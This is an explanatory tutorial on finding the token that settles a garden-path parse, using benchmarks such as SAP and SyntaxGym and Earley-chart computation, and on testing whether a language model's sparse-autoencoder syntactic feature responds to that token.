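# Finding the word that settles a parse, and testing whether a language model's syntactic feature responds to it

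## Parse decisions, decisive tokens and features

"After the politician signed the bill was ..." is the beginning of a grammatical English sentence, though most readers need a second look to see it. At first "the bill" looks like the thing the politician signed. Then comes "was", which needs a subject, and the only noun phrase left to serve as one is "the bill". The two readings divide the words differently:

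- Object reading: After [the politician signed the bill], the reporters left.
- Subject reading: After [the politician signed], the bill was published.

A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose beginning favours a reading that a later word rules out. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) note in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* that people slow down most at the word where the structure becomes clear and at the words just after it.

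The same ambiguity arises for language models. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each one, computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers who study these models' internals often report a *feature*, a direction or unit in the model's activations that they take to stand for one property. Some of these properties are grammatical, such as a noun being an object. If a feature really stands for "object", it should respond to the word that settles whether the noun is one. This is tricky to check because the result depends on which word settles the question and where in the sentence the feature is measured. The opening example comes from Hanna and Mueller's *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of the features behind a model's choice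 between the two readings.

### The word that settles the question

The *decision* is the grammatical question to be settled, here whether "the bill" is the object of "signed" or the subject of a new clause. Each possible answer is a *reading*. "After" means that a main clause must come later, but neither "After" nor "the politician" indicates whether the coming verb will have an object. The first token that bears on the decision is "signed", which can take an object or do without one, so "signed" is the *onset of the ambiguity*. Hanna and Mueller's control sentences replace "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, or with "arrived", which cannot have one. Either replacement settles the decision before "the bill" appears.

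After "signed", the evidence favors reading "the bill" as the object. A noun phrase that directly follows such a verb, with no comma between, is usually its object, and politicians sign bills. These are *early cues*, which make the object reading more likely without settling the decision. The *decisive token* is the first token after which every grammatical completion of the sentence gives the decision the same answer. Here it is "was", because every completion after it has "the bill" as a subject.

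The word "was" settles the parse for nearly every grammatical completion, but not all. Many speakers accept the loose sentence "After the politician signed the bill was when the trouble started", in which "the bill" is still an object. A comma in place of "was" is weaker evidence. Hanna and Mueller treat it as the mark of the object reading, which is sensible as a rough measure, but "After the politician signed the bill, by then a year late, was published" is a possible (if badly punctuated) sentence with the subject reading. "Every grammatical completion" has a definite meaning only relative to a stated grammar, and with a small enough grammar one can compute the decisive token exactly. For ordinary purposes, "was" is decisive and the comma comes close.

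The *readout position* is the token position at which an experimenter measures the feature's activation or the model's next-word prediction. Hanna and Mueller measure the prediction at "bill", where they compare the probabilities of a comma and "was" as the next token. The model has not yet read "was" at that point. A *token edit* replaces only one token in the sentence, so that the decision changes.

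Three garden-path types dominate this literature. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, illustrate all three with sentences about a lamb. The table lists their examples with a case of number agreement. The opening sentence about the bill is an NP/Z example.

| Type | Example | Decision | Onset | Decisive token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | Is "the lamb" the object of "attacked" or the subject of the main clause? | attacked | remained |
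| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained calm | Is "the lamb" the object of "found" or the subject of a clause inside the sentence? | found | remained |
| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | Is "fed" the main verb or the start of a relative clause? | fed | remained |
| Number agreement | The keys to the cabinet are | Must the verb be singular or plural? | keys | keys |

The labels abbreviate the competing analyses. In NP/Z, the verb's complement is either a noun phrase or nothing ("zero"), and in NP/S it is either a noun phrase or a whole sentence. MV/RR stands for main verb or reduced relative, which is a relative clause without its "who was". On the correct reading of the MV/RR example, somebody fed the girl the lamb. A comma after "attacked" removes the ambiguity in NP/Z, as does "that" after "found" in NP/S and "who was" before "fed" in MV/RR. Readers have most trouble with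 MV/RR and least with NP/S, according to the experiments that Zhou and colleagues summarise. Ding (2026) points out in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* that the noun phrase in an NP/S sentence stays inside the verb's complement under both readings, while in NP/Z and MV/RR the reader has to remove an attachment already made.

Number agreement works differently. In "The keys to the cabinet", "the" could go with a singular or plural noun, so the verb's number is open until "keys" settles it. The difficulty comes afterwards, from "cabinet", a singular noun right beside the verb that doesn't affect the verb's form. Researchers call such a noun an attractor. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), an early study of an older kind of network that also reads from left to right, found that errors rose with the number of attractors. The usual test, described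 in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), gives a model the words up to the verb and compares the probabilities of the verb's singular and plural forms.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) has a typical item, "The keys on the table", that stops just before the verb, with "is" and "are" as the competing next words. If "keys" is changed to "key", the subject noun no longer settles the verb's number on the strict definition, since the sentence could continue "The key on the table and the lamp are ...". Requiring the next token to be the verb rules out that continuation, so the subject noun alone determines the answer.

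### What a feature is, and when it fires

At every layer, a language model has a vector of numbers for each token position, called its activations or *state*. Single entries of that vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller mention one from earlier work that responded to sentences about song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as another list of numbers, usually much longer, in which nearly all entries are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early applications to language models, trains a small network with one hidden layer to reproduce the model's activation vector, under a penalty that pushes most hidden values to zero.

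In the form that Hanna and Mueller use, the autoencoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector at one token position, $\mathbf{f}$ is the sparse list and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training sets the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a slightly more general encoder, $\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ can be ReLU or another nonlinearity. With ReLU the two encoders are equivalent, because subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ before the multiplication only shifts the offset by a constant.

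A feature, in this usage, is one entry of $\mathbf{f}$. Written out for feature $i$ at token position $t$, the encoder gives

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) = \max\big(0,\; \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{b}_d) + b_i\big),$$

with $\mathbf{w}_i$ the $i$-th row of $W_e$ and $b_i$ the $i$-th entry of $\mathbf{b}_e$. The feature *fires* at that token if the result is above zero, or above some threshold that the experimenter states. Geometrically, the state has to lie far enough along the direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ to overcome the offset. The autoencoders that Hanna and Mueller used for their smaller model have 32,768 such features each, and on any given token almost all of them are silent.

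The equation doesn't refer to grammar. *Position* (2025), a paper about what sparse autoencoders are useful for, distinguishes features from concepts. A concept is a description in ordinary language, and a feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. "This noun is an object" is a concept. The claim that a particular feature corresponds to it is empirical, and usually starts from someone looking at the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. In the equation, the activation at position $t$ depends only on $\mathbf{x}_t$, which matters for testing that claim.

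### Why an earlier state cannot depend on a later word

Most current language models are causal transformers, which process text from left to right. Editing the decisive token therefore cannot change any state before it, because at every layer a state depends only on its own and earlier positions.

Write $\mathbf{x}_t^{(l)}$ for the state at position $t$ after layer $l$. At the bottom, $\mathbf{x}_t^{(0)}$ encodes token $t$ and its position, so it depends on no other token. Each layer then applies attention, which moves information between positions, and a few other operations, which treat every position separately. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the pseudocode. Attention comes with a mask, and for a left-to-right model the mask lets position $t$ draw on position $s$ only if $s \le t$. Everywhere else the algorithm sets the attention score to minus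 infinity, and the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights) makes that a weight of exactly zero. So

$$\mathbf{x}_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(\mathbf{x}_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_t^{(l-1)}\big).$$

The states after layer 1 therefore depend on no token later than $t$. The states after layer 2 are computed from those states, so they also depend on no token later than $t$. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

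If each word is one token, "bill" is token 6 in the opening example and "was" is token 7. Replacing "was" with a comma leaves the states at positions 1 to 6 unchanged at every layer, up to hardware rounding error and provided the edit does not change how the earlier text splits into tokens. The value of any feature at "bill" is also unchanged, because it is computed from the state at "bill" alone. More training or a larger model would not change this.

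Ding's example is a pair of sentences that begin "While the man hunted the deer ran" and "While the man hunted the deer it ran". "The deer" is the subject of "ran" in the first, but in the second "it" is the subject and "the deer" is the object of "hunted". The model's states at "the deer" are still identical in the two sentences, because every token up to that point is the same. Later positions can use those states through attention, and the state at "ran" may well encode the corrected analysis, but it cannot change the earlier states at "the deer".

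BERT is the standard contrast to a causal model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built a transformer in which every position draws on both its left and its right context in all layers. The mask is 1 everywhere, so the state at "bill" can differ according to whether "was" or a comma follows. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, measured how much such states change. They fed BERT a sentence one word at a time, recomputed all the states at each step, and took the cosine distance between each word's old and new states. In a causal model, this distance would always be zero. In the unambiguous controls for their NP/S and MV/RR sentences, adding the next word changed a word's state by nearly 0.4 on average, and adding the fourth word after it changed the state by only 0.04 or 0.05. In the garden-path versions, the first verb's state still changed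 by about 0.15 once the model had read into the disambiguating region. The exact sizes deserve little weight, because there were only 24 sentences per type and, by their own account, the spread was sometimes large.

A measurement therefore cannot reflect a decisive token that comes after the readout position. For example, a measurement at "bill" cannot reflect "was", which comes later. In "The keys to the cabinet", the decisive token comes before "cabinet", so a measurement at "cabinet" can reflect it.

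### Two meanings of "too early"

Suppose a feature labeled "object" fires somewhere before "was". Someone may complain that it fires too early, which could mean either of two things.

If the feature fires before the ambiguity begins, at "politician" for instance, the model has not yet processed any evidence relevant to this decision, not even the verb whose object is in question. The activation could reflect a general expectation about English clauses, or something cruder. Hanna and Mueller found a feature that fires only on the word "the" and still has some effect on which continuation the model favours. If the feature often fires this early, that is a good reason to doubt its label.

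The complaint may instead be that the feature fires at "bill", between the onset and the decisive token. This is not a mistake, because the evidence the model has read by then makes the object reading more likely, and a feature that tracks the more likely reading should be active. But the activation can't be a response to "was", which the model has not yet read. An experimenter who measures the feature only at "bill" can't learn whether it would have responded to "was", and this limit of the measurement is little evidence for or against the feature.

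Activity before the onset is easy to confuse with activity before the settling word. Hanna and Mueller remark that many influential features were active before relevant syntactic information for either reading had appeared. If "signed" counts as relevant information, the remark is about activity before the onset, and it is a serious finding. If only a settling word counts, the remark applies to every feature active at "bill", because a causal model cannot use words that come later.

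To test whether a claimed syntactic feature responds to the decisive token or only to what came before, one can edit that token in a causal model and read the feature there or later. A feature that fires on every "was" would also pass this test, so one needs control sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill that was ...", where "was" belongs to a relative clause and leaves the role of "the bill" open.

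## Marking the disambiguating word by hand: the SAP benchmark and SyntaxGym

Psycholinguists were marking disambiguating words by hand long before anyone looked for features in a language model. They wanted to know where readers slow down. A mark that is one word off, or that covers three words, is often good enough for that, but not for measuring a feature at a single token position.

### How a control isolates one word

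Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, use this pair:

- The suspect sent the file **deserved** further investigation.
- The suspect who was sent the file **deserved** further investigation.

After "The suspect sent the file", most readers take "sent" as the main verb, and a continuation such as "to the lawyer" would prove them right. "Deserved" points to the other reading, in which somebody sent the suspect the file. Reading time at "deserved" alone doesn't show what the change of reading costs, because people read long or rare words slowly in any sentence. The control takes care of this. There "who was" settles the question early, so "deserved" is the same word with the same role but has nothing left to disambiguate. The garden-path effect is the difference:

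$$\text{effect} = \mathrm{RT}(\textit{deserved} \mid \text{ambiguous}) - \mathrm{RT}(\textit{deserved} \mid \text{control}).$$

The same ending also works for NP/S ("The suspect showed the file deserved ...") and NP/Z ("Because the suspect changed the file deserved ...").

### The SAP benchmark

These sentences come from the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing (SAP) benchmark. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) collected reading times for it from 2,000 native English speakers, using self-paced reading. In this method, dashes hide the sentence, and each key press reveals the next word and hides the previous one. The time between presses is the reading time for the visible word.

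Each person read 92 sentences, of which 40 were ordinary prose. The other 52 covered 13 conditions with four sentences each, too few for readers to get used to a construction. Each of the three garden-path types has 24 items, and an item keeps the same disambiguating word and two words after it ("remained relatively calm") across all three types.

Huang and colleagues accepted a verb only if a large corpus of American English had at least one example of it in the rarer structure without the comma, "that" or "who was" that would mark that structure. They also had people rate the unambiguous versions for plausibility, and revised the items until the average rating for each condition passed 5 on a 7-point scale.

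For every construction, they marked a critical word and measured the effect at that word and at each of the next two. The effect was usually largest one word after the critical word, and the table gives the values at that position.

| Construction | Example, with the critical word in bold | Slowdown one word later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb **remained** relatively calm | 202 ms (179–224) |
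| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb **remained** relatively calm | 150 ms (117–184) |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb **remained** relatively calm | 64 ms (34–92) |
| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors **stops** working | 57 ms (45–70) |
| Relative clause on the distant noun | the executive of the assistants who **decides** | 27 ms (16–36) |
| Relative clause on the nearby noun | the executives of the assistant who **decides** | no reliable effect |
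| Object relative clause | The bus driver that **the** kids followed | no reliable effect |

The controls don't match the ambiguous sentences perfectly, because "deserved" is the sixth word in the ambiguous sentence and the eighth in the control, and people speed up as a sentence goes on. In the ordinary prose, though, reading time fell by only about 1.3 to 1.5 ms with each word, so the mismatch accounts for roughly 3 ms of the 202 ms effect.

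The effect varied a good deal between sentences, which the averages don't show. It ranged from 59 to 258 ms across individual NP/Z items, and about a third of the NP/S items showed no effect distinguishable from zero. People also did not always interpret the sentence correctly after reading past the critical word. They answered questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly only 44% of the time for MV/RR and 37% for NP/Z.

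### SyntaxGym: regions and inequalities

SyntaxGym applies the same kind of design to language models. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) presents 34 test suites, 33 of them adapted from earlier studies. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a website and command-line tools for running such suites.

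A suite usually has 20 to 30 items, each in several conditions. *CausalGym* (2024) explains that all items in a suite share one ordered list of named regions. For instance, one agreement suite has the regions `np_subj` for the subject, `prep_np` for a distracting phrase and `matrix_verb` for the verb. A prediction is a set of inequalities between the model's surprisal at particular regions in different conditions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, $S(w \mid C) = -\log_2 p(w \mid C)$, so an unexpected word has high surprisal.

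Hu and colleagues work through an MV/RR example, "The child kicked in the chaos found ...". Its regions are a subject ("The child"), an optional relative marker, a verb, a phrase ("in the chaos") and the measured region ("found"). Only the relative marker and the verb differ across the four conditions:

| Condition | Relative marker | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | kicked |
| B | none | forgotten |
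| C | who was | kicked |
| D | who was | forgotten |

"Kicked" can be a past tense or a participle, so A is ambiguous. "Forgotten" can only be a participle (the past tense is "forgot"), so B isn't. Writing $S_A$ for the surprisal of "found" in condition A, the prediction has three parts:

$$S_B < S_A, \qquad S_C < S_A, \qquad S_C - S_D < S_A - S_B .$$

The third inequality is needed because "kicked" and "forgotten" are different words, and "found" might be more likely after one of them for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity. The difference $S_C - S_D$ measures this effect where both sentences are unambiguous, and the difference between A and B has to be larger.

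With invented values of 14, 10, 9 and 8 bits for A to D, the item passes, since $9 - 8 = 1$ is less than $14 - 10 = 4$. If B were 13.5, the first two inequalities would still hold, but the item would fail because $14 - 13.5 = 0.5$ is less than 1. A model's score on the suite is the share of items that satisfy all three inequalities. Random guessing would score about 25% across all the suites.

All four sentences are grammatical. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021), which uses sixteen suites adapted from this set, points out that the predictions for such sentences rest on a preference for the main-verb analysis rather than on a difference in grammaticality. The suite therefore shows that "found" is unexpected in A, but not that it settles the parse.

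### What a hand-made mark guarantees

Slowdowns spill over onto later words, so the slowest word may not be the decisive one. The lag between comprehension and button presses in self-paced reading does not fully explain this spillover. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading the same items in full view and still found it. The ambiguity added 313 ms before readers moved past the critical word when they looked back from it, compared with 584 ms for the following word when they looked back from that one.

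Subtracting one word from the position of the slowdown won't work either, because the delay isn't constant. Zhou and colleagues note that the large slowdown comes earlier in the region for NP/Z than for the other two types. Object relatives are even less clear. Before the experiment, Huang and colleagues registered "followed" as the critical word in "The bus driver that the kids followed". They later called that a mistake and moved the mark to the "the" after "that", which is the first word that differs from the subject relative "that followed the kids". The slowdown still appeared at "followed", perhaps as spillover from "the kids".

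Regions of several words raise a different problem. One SyntaxGym suite compares "What he did after coming in from the rain was eat a hot meal" with a version that has "devoured" in place of "did". The measured region is "eat a hot meal". *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (2024) gives the surprisal of a stretch of text running from token $s$ to token $e$, which is simply the sum over its tokens:

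$$S = -\log p(x_{\le e}) + \log p(x_{\le s-1}) = \sum_{t=s}^{e} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The sum works for testing an inequality, but it can't show which token produced the difference. A grammarian would point to "eat", where a verb phrase begins, but a model could satisfy the inequality through a difference at "meal".

In agreement items, the mark is on a single word, but it is the wrong word for present purposes. In "the doctors stops", the error becomes visible at "stops", but "doctors", one word earlier, settles the verb's number. In the SyntaxGym agreement suite, the word that settles the number is likewise inside `np_subj`, not `matrix_verb`.

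Even a single marked word in a garden-path sentence can fail to meet the strict definition. Hu and colleagues use the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". "Found" can be a participle as well as a past tense, so the sentence could instead continue "found in any playground", with "kicked" as the main verb. The decisive token is therefore "her". "Deserved" is ambiguous in the same way ("the file deserved by nobody" is odd but grammatical), but "deserves", the form that Timkey and colleagues print, is not.

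The NP/Z item has an exception. In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained a mystery", "the lamb" is the object of "attacked", because "when" introduces a question rather than a time. So "remained" settles the parse of the item only if one excludes this use of "when". An item that begins with "after" avoids the problem.

The SAP items are still suitable for reading experiments, which need a sentence to be ambiguous before the critical word and acceptable at the end. The checks on the items establish both. Nobody had a reason to check that every grammatical continuation after the critical word supports the same parse.

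### Does "by" settle a reduced relative?

In "The defendant examined by the lawyer was unreliable", the decision is whether "examined" is the main verb or the start of a reduced relative clause, and the onset is "examined". An annotator might well mark "by" as the disambiguating word, because after a verb like this one it usually introduces whoever did the examining. That makes "examined" a passive participle and the defendant the person examined.

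But "by" can also follow a main verb. "The defendant examined by candlelight every letter in the box" is stiff and old-fashioned but grammatical. "Examined" is its main verb, and the object comes late because it is long. With another subject, the main verb doesn't even need an object, as in "The professor examined by video link last year", where "examined" means "held exams". So "by" is a very strong early cue, but the decisive token is "was", which needs a subject, and the only possible one is the whole phrase "the defendant examined by the lawyer".

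Plausibility can move a reader's decision even earlier. If the sentence begins "The evidence examined", most people will suspect a relative clause at once, since evidence doesn't examine anything. But the grammar still allows "The evidence examined the lawyer", so marking "examined" as the disambiguating word would record what people know about evidence.

The choice of decisive word affects what we can conclude about a claimed reduced-relative feature. Suppose the feature fires at "by" and stays active through "was". If annotators mark "by" as decisive, the feature appears to respond to the word that settles the parse. If they mark "was", the same activations show a response to an early cue and leave open whether the feature responds to "was" at all. Annotators could reasonably ignore postponed objects and phrases like "by candlelight", which would make "by" decisive, but they have to state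 that choice explicitly.

### From a marked region to one token index

The following procedure turns a hand-marked region into a single position in a model's input.

1. **Write down the decision, its possible readings and the onset.** In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", for instance, the onset is "fed".

2. **Find the decisive word.** Start at the onset, not at the beginning of the marked region, since the decisive word may come before it. After each word, try to finish the sentence with the reading that the actual sentence ends up ruling out. A silly completion counts as long as it is grammatical. The first word after which no such completion exists is the decisive word. Note any uses excluded by choice, such as "when" as a question word. If a word makes the other reading merely implausible, record it as an early cue.

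3. **Locate that word among the tokens.** Run the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) on the whole sentence, and use the character positions of the tokens to find those that overlap the word. Running it on the word alone is risky, because many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word and may split it differently without one. A start marker at the front of the input shifts every index by one. Do this separately for the control, where the same word has a different index.

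4. **If the word is several tokens, repeat the test on the pieces.** Suppose a tokenizer splits "remained" into "remain" and "ed". After "The girl fed the lamb remain", the next piece could be "s", as in "The girl fed the lamb remains to the dog", and "fed" would be the main verb. So "ed" is the decisive token. When the pieces are hard to judge, take the last one, where the model has the whole word. Strictly, even a last piece can turn out to be the start of a longer word ("found" and then "ation"), so state that the annotation treats the word as finished there.

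5. **Measure the feature at that index or later.** Surprisal invites an error of one position here. The model computes the probability of "found" from its state at "chaos", the token before, so code that stores the surprisal of "found" may file it under either index. A feature's response to "found" can appear only in the state at "found" or after it.

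## Computing the decisive token from a grammar: a worked example

An annotator looking for a completion with the other reading may not think of one, but a program given a written grammar can check every completion, even when there are infinitely many. The result holds only for that grammar, so it helps to start with a grammar small enough to check by hand.

### A strict and a graded definition

Let $w_1 \dots w_n$ be the words of a sentence, and let $C_t$ be the set of all parses of all grammatical sentences that begin with $w_1 \dots w_t$. Each parse $T$ gives the decision an answer $d(T)$, such as "object" or "subject". The decisive token is word number

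$$t^* = \min\{\,t : d(T) = d(T') \text{ for all } T, T' \in C_t\,\}.$$

Each new word can remove parses from $C_t$ but never add any, because a sentence that begins with the first seven words also begins with the first six. So once all the parses agree on the decision, they still agree at every later word. A sentence that is still ambiguous at its final full stop has no decisive token.

The parses have to agree only on the decision. *Incremental Interpretation* discusses the fragment "Mary thinks John", which has arbitrarily many partial trees because "John" can sit at any depth in the clause that follows. "Mary" is the subject of "thinks" in all of them, so this decision is settled even though most of the structure is not.

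For the graded version, the grammar needs a probability for each rule. The probability of a parse is then the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of answer $a$ after $t$ words is

$$p_t(a) = \frac{\sum_{T \in C_t,\; d(T) = a} P(T)}{\sum_{T \in C_t} P(T)} .$$

For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the graded decisive token is the first $t$ from which one answer's probability stays above $1 - \varepsilon$ for the rest of the sentence. It never comes later than the strict decisive token $t^*$, since one answer has probability 1 from $t^*$ onwards.

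The condition about the rest of the sentence handles garden paths, where one answer can be very probable for six words and impossible at the seventh. Without that condition, one of the first six words would count as decisive.

### "When the girl attacked the lamb remained"

The example is the NP/Z sentence from the SAP benchmark, cut off at "remained". SC stands for the subordinate clause at the front, and the other symbols are the usual ones for sentence, noun phrase, verb phrase, noun and verb.

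| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → SC NP VP | 1 |
| SC → when NP V NP | 0.8 |
| SC → when NP V | 0.2 |
| NP → the N | 1 |
| N → girl, lamb or one of 62 other nouns | 1/64 each |
| V → attacked | $v$ |
| VP → remained | 1/4 |

Other verbs share the rest of V's probability, and other verb phrases, none of which begins with "the", share the rest of VP's probability. The decision is whether the noun phrase after "attacked" is the verb's object. In this grammar, that is equivalent to which SC rule applies, so the decision has a probability from the first word on, before "the lamb" appears.

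The table adds up the probabilities of all complete sentences that begin with the words so far, separately for each reading.

| Words so far | Object reading | Subject reading | Probability of "object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| when | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| when the girl | 0.8/64 | 0.2/64 | 0.8 |
| when the girl attacked | 0.8$v$/64 | 0.2$v$/64 | 0.8 |
| when the girl attacked the lamb | 0.8$v$/4096 | 0.2$v$/4096 | 0.8 |
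| when the girl attacked the lamb remained | 0 | 0.05$v$/4096 | 0 |

Through word 6, each word multiplies both columns by the same factor, so the SC rules alone determine their ratio. Word 7, "remained", is the decisive token. It is impossible on the object reading, because the main clause has not yet begun and its subject must start with "the". On the subject reading it has probability 1/4, which reduces 0.2 to 0.05.

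The graded definition also gives word 7 for any tolerance up to 0.8, but in other sentences a large tolerance can pick a token that comes too early. In "when the girl attacked the lamb the girl remained", "the lamb" is the object, and that answer has probability 0.8 from the start. With a tolerance of 0.25, the graded decisive token is therefore "when", whereas the strict one is the third "the". In this grammar a tolerance has to be below 0.2 to be useful, and in general it should be smaller than the probability of the less likely reading at the start.

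"When the girl attacked the lamb remained a mystery" needs a rule that the toy grammar lacks, because the "when" clause is the subject of "remained". Suppose S → SC VP has probability 0.01 and the original S rule has probability 0.99. After "remained", the object reading has weight $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$ and the subject reading has weight $0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$, leaving out factors common to both. The probability of "object" falls to 0.039 rather than 0, so "remained" is no longer strictly decisive. It still passes with a tolerance of 0.05, as long as the words after it do not make the object reading likely again. Ending the sentence with "a mystery" could do that, but ending it with "calm" would not.

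### Moving the decisive token

Small changes to the sentence move the decisive token, provided the grammar has the rules to go with them.

To handle "slept", the grammar needs a class of verbs that never take an object. If the new rule, SC → when NP V$_i$, has a probability of 0.1, the other two scale down to 0.72 and 0.18. Before the verb, "object" has probability 0.72. "Attacked" raises it to 0.8, since $0.72/(0.72+0.18) = 0.8$. "Slept" lowers it to 0, so with "slept" the decisive token is word 4. The addition also makes "attacked" the onset of the ambiguity. In the original grammar, the verb carried no information because all verbs behaved alike.

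To handle the comma, the grammar needs a version of the objectless rule that ends in a comma, SC → when NP V ",". No rule puts a comma between a verb and its object, so the comma after "attacked" is decisive. English also marks case on "they", so if the grammar allows "they" only as a main-clause subject and "them" only as an object, "they" is decisive as soon as it appears. "It" has the same form in both positions, so it does not settle the parse.

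| Sentence | Decisive token | Position |
|---|---|---|
| when the girl attacked the lamb remained | remained | 7 |
| when the girl slept the lamb remained | slept | 4 |
| when the girl attacked, the lamb remained | the comma | 5 |
| when the girl attacked they remained | they | 5 |
| when the girl attacked it remained | remained | 6 |

The sentences with "attacked" and "slept" are a useful pair for a feature study because "lamb" is word 6 in both, after "slept" but before "remained".

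### How an Earley chart lists the open analyses

Listing completions one by one doesn't work for any grammar with recursion. Earley's parsing algorithm (1970) avoids this by recording how much of each rule has been matched. *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities* (Stolcke, 1993) describes the parser as a generator that keeps track of every derivation consistent with the input so far. Its records, called items or states, are rules with a dot in them. In "SC → when NP V • NP", the parser has found "when", a noun phrase and a verb, and another noun phrase must come next. An item also stores the position where its phrase began.

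After each word the parser applies three operations until they yield nothing new:

- **Prediction:** if a dot stands before a category, add that category's rules with the dot at the start.
- **Scanning:** if a dot stands before the word that comes next, move the dot past it.
- **Completion:** if a rule is finished, move the dot in every item that was waiting for that category at that position.

The chart is the collection of all these items, with one set per position. These are the ones that matter for the toy sentence:

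| After | Object reading | Subject reading |
|---|---|---|
| attacked | SC → when NP V • NP | SC → when NP V •, which gives S → SC • NP VP |
| the | NP → the • N | the same item |
| lamb | SC → when NP V NP •, which gives S → SC • NP VP | S → SC NP • VP |
| remained | none | S → SC NP VP • |

After "attacked", both readings need a noun phrase, and the parser predicts it only once. The two readings then share the item for "the lamb" while the parser builds it. Once the noun phrase is finished, the completion step advances both items that needed it, and the readings separate again. This sharing keeps the chart finite even for "Mary thinks John".

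The chart matches the strict definition exactly, provided that every category in the grammar can produce some string of words. *Efficient Semiring-Weighted Earley Parsing* (Opedal, Zmigrod and colleagues, 2023) states that the algorithm derives an item if and only if the item can appear in a parse of some string that begins with the words so far. If a rule mentions a category that cannot produce any string of words, the chart can show a reading as open although no sentence could finish it. The remedy is to mark the categories that can produce words, repeat until no more qualify, and delete the rest along with the rules that mention them.

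Only the newest item set shows which readings are still possible. The completed object clause stays in the set for "lamb" after the parser has read "remained", so a program that searches the whole chart will wrongly report that the object reading is still possible. Running the parser once per reading, each time without the rule for the other reading, avoids this problem. Without SC → when NP V, the item set after "remained" is empty, which Stolcke gives as the sign of an impossible prefix, while without SC → when NP V NP, the set is not empty. This shortcut works because every toy sentence has exactly one SC. In a larger grammar, the same rule may apply again later in the sentence, so the clause in question would need its own category labels.

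*Parsing Incomplete Sentences* (Lang, 1988) gives a method that computes $C_t$ more directly. The input may contain a star, which stands for any number of unknown words. At the star, the parser can apply scanning steps any number of times without moving forward in the input. The output is a grammar that generates all the parses, usually infinitely many. For "when the girl attacked the lamb *", this grammar would generate parses that use either SC rule. With "remained" added before the star, it would generate only parses that use the objectless rule.

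### Prefix probabilities

The denominator of $p_t(a)$ is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words so far, known as the *prefix probability*. Jelinek and Lafferty (1991), in *Computation of the Probability of Initial Substring Generation by Stochastic Context-Free Grammars*, computed it for use in speech recognition, where the probability of the next word is the prefix probability with that word divided by the prefix probability without it. The same ratio gives a word's surprisal under the toy grammar. The graded definition instead uses the same words in the numerator and the denominator, but the numerator sums over only the parses that give one answer, while the denominator sums over all of them.

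Stolcke computes these sums during Earley parsing. Each item carries a forward probability, the total probability of the partial derivations that lead to it. Prediction multiplies the forward probability by the probability of the new rule, and scanning leaves it unchanged. Completion multiplies the waiting item's forward probability by the probability that the finished phrase expands into exactly the words it covers.

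In the toy sentence, the two items waiting after "attacked" have forward probabilities 0.8$v$/64 and 0.2$v$/64. They predict the same noun phrase, which has their sum, $v$/64. "Lamb" contributes a factor of 1/64, so the scanned item N → lamb • has $v$/4096. This is the prefix probability of the six words, summed over both readings. The readings have separate probabilities again at completion, when the waiting items advance with 0.8$v$/4096 and 0.2$v$/4096. Running the algorithm once per reading gives the same two numbers, provided the remaining SC rule keeps its probability of 0.8 or 0.2. Rescaling that probability to 1 removes the difference between the readings that the calculation is meant to measure.

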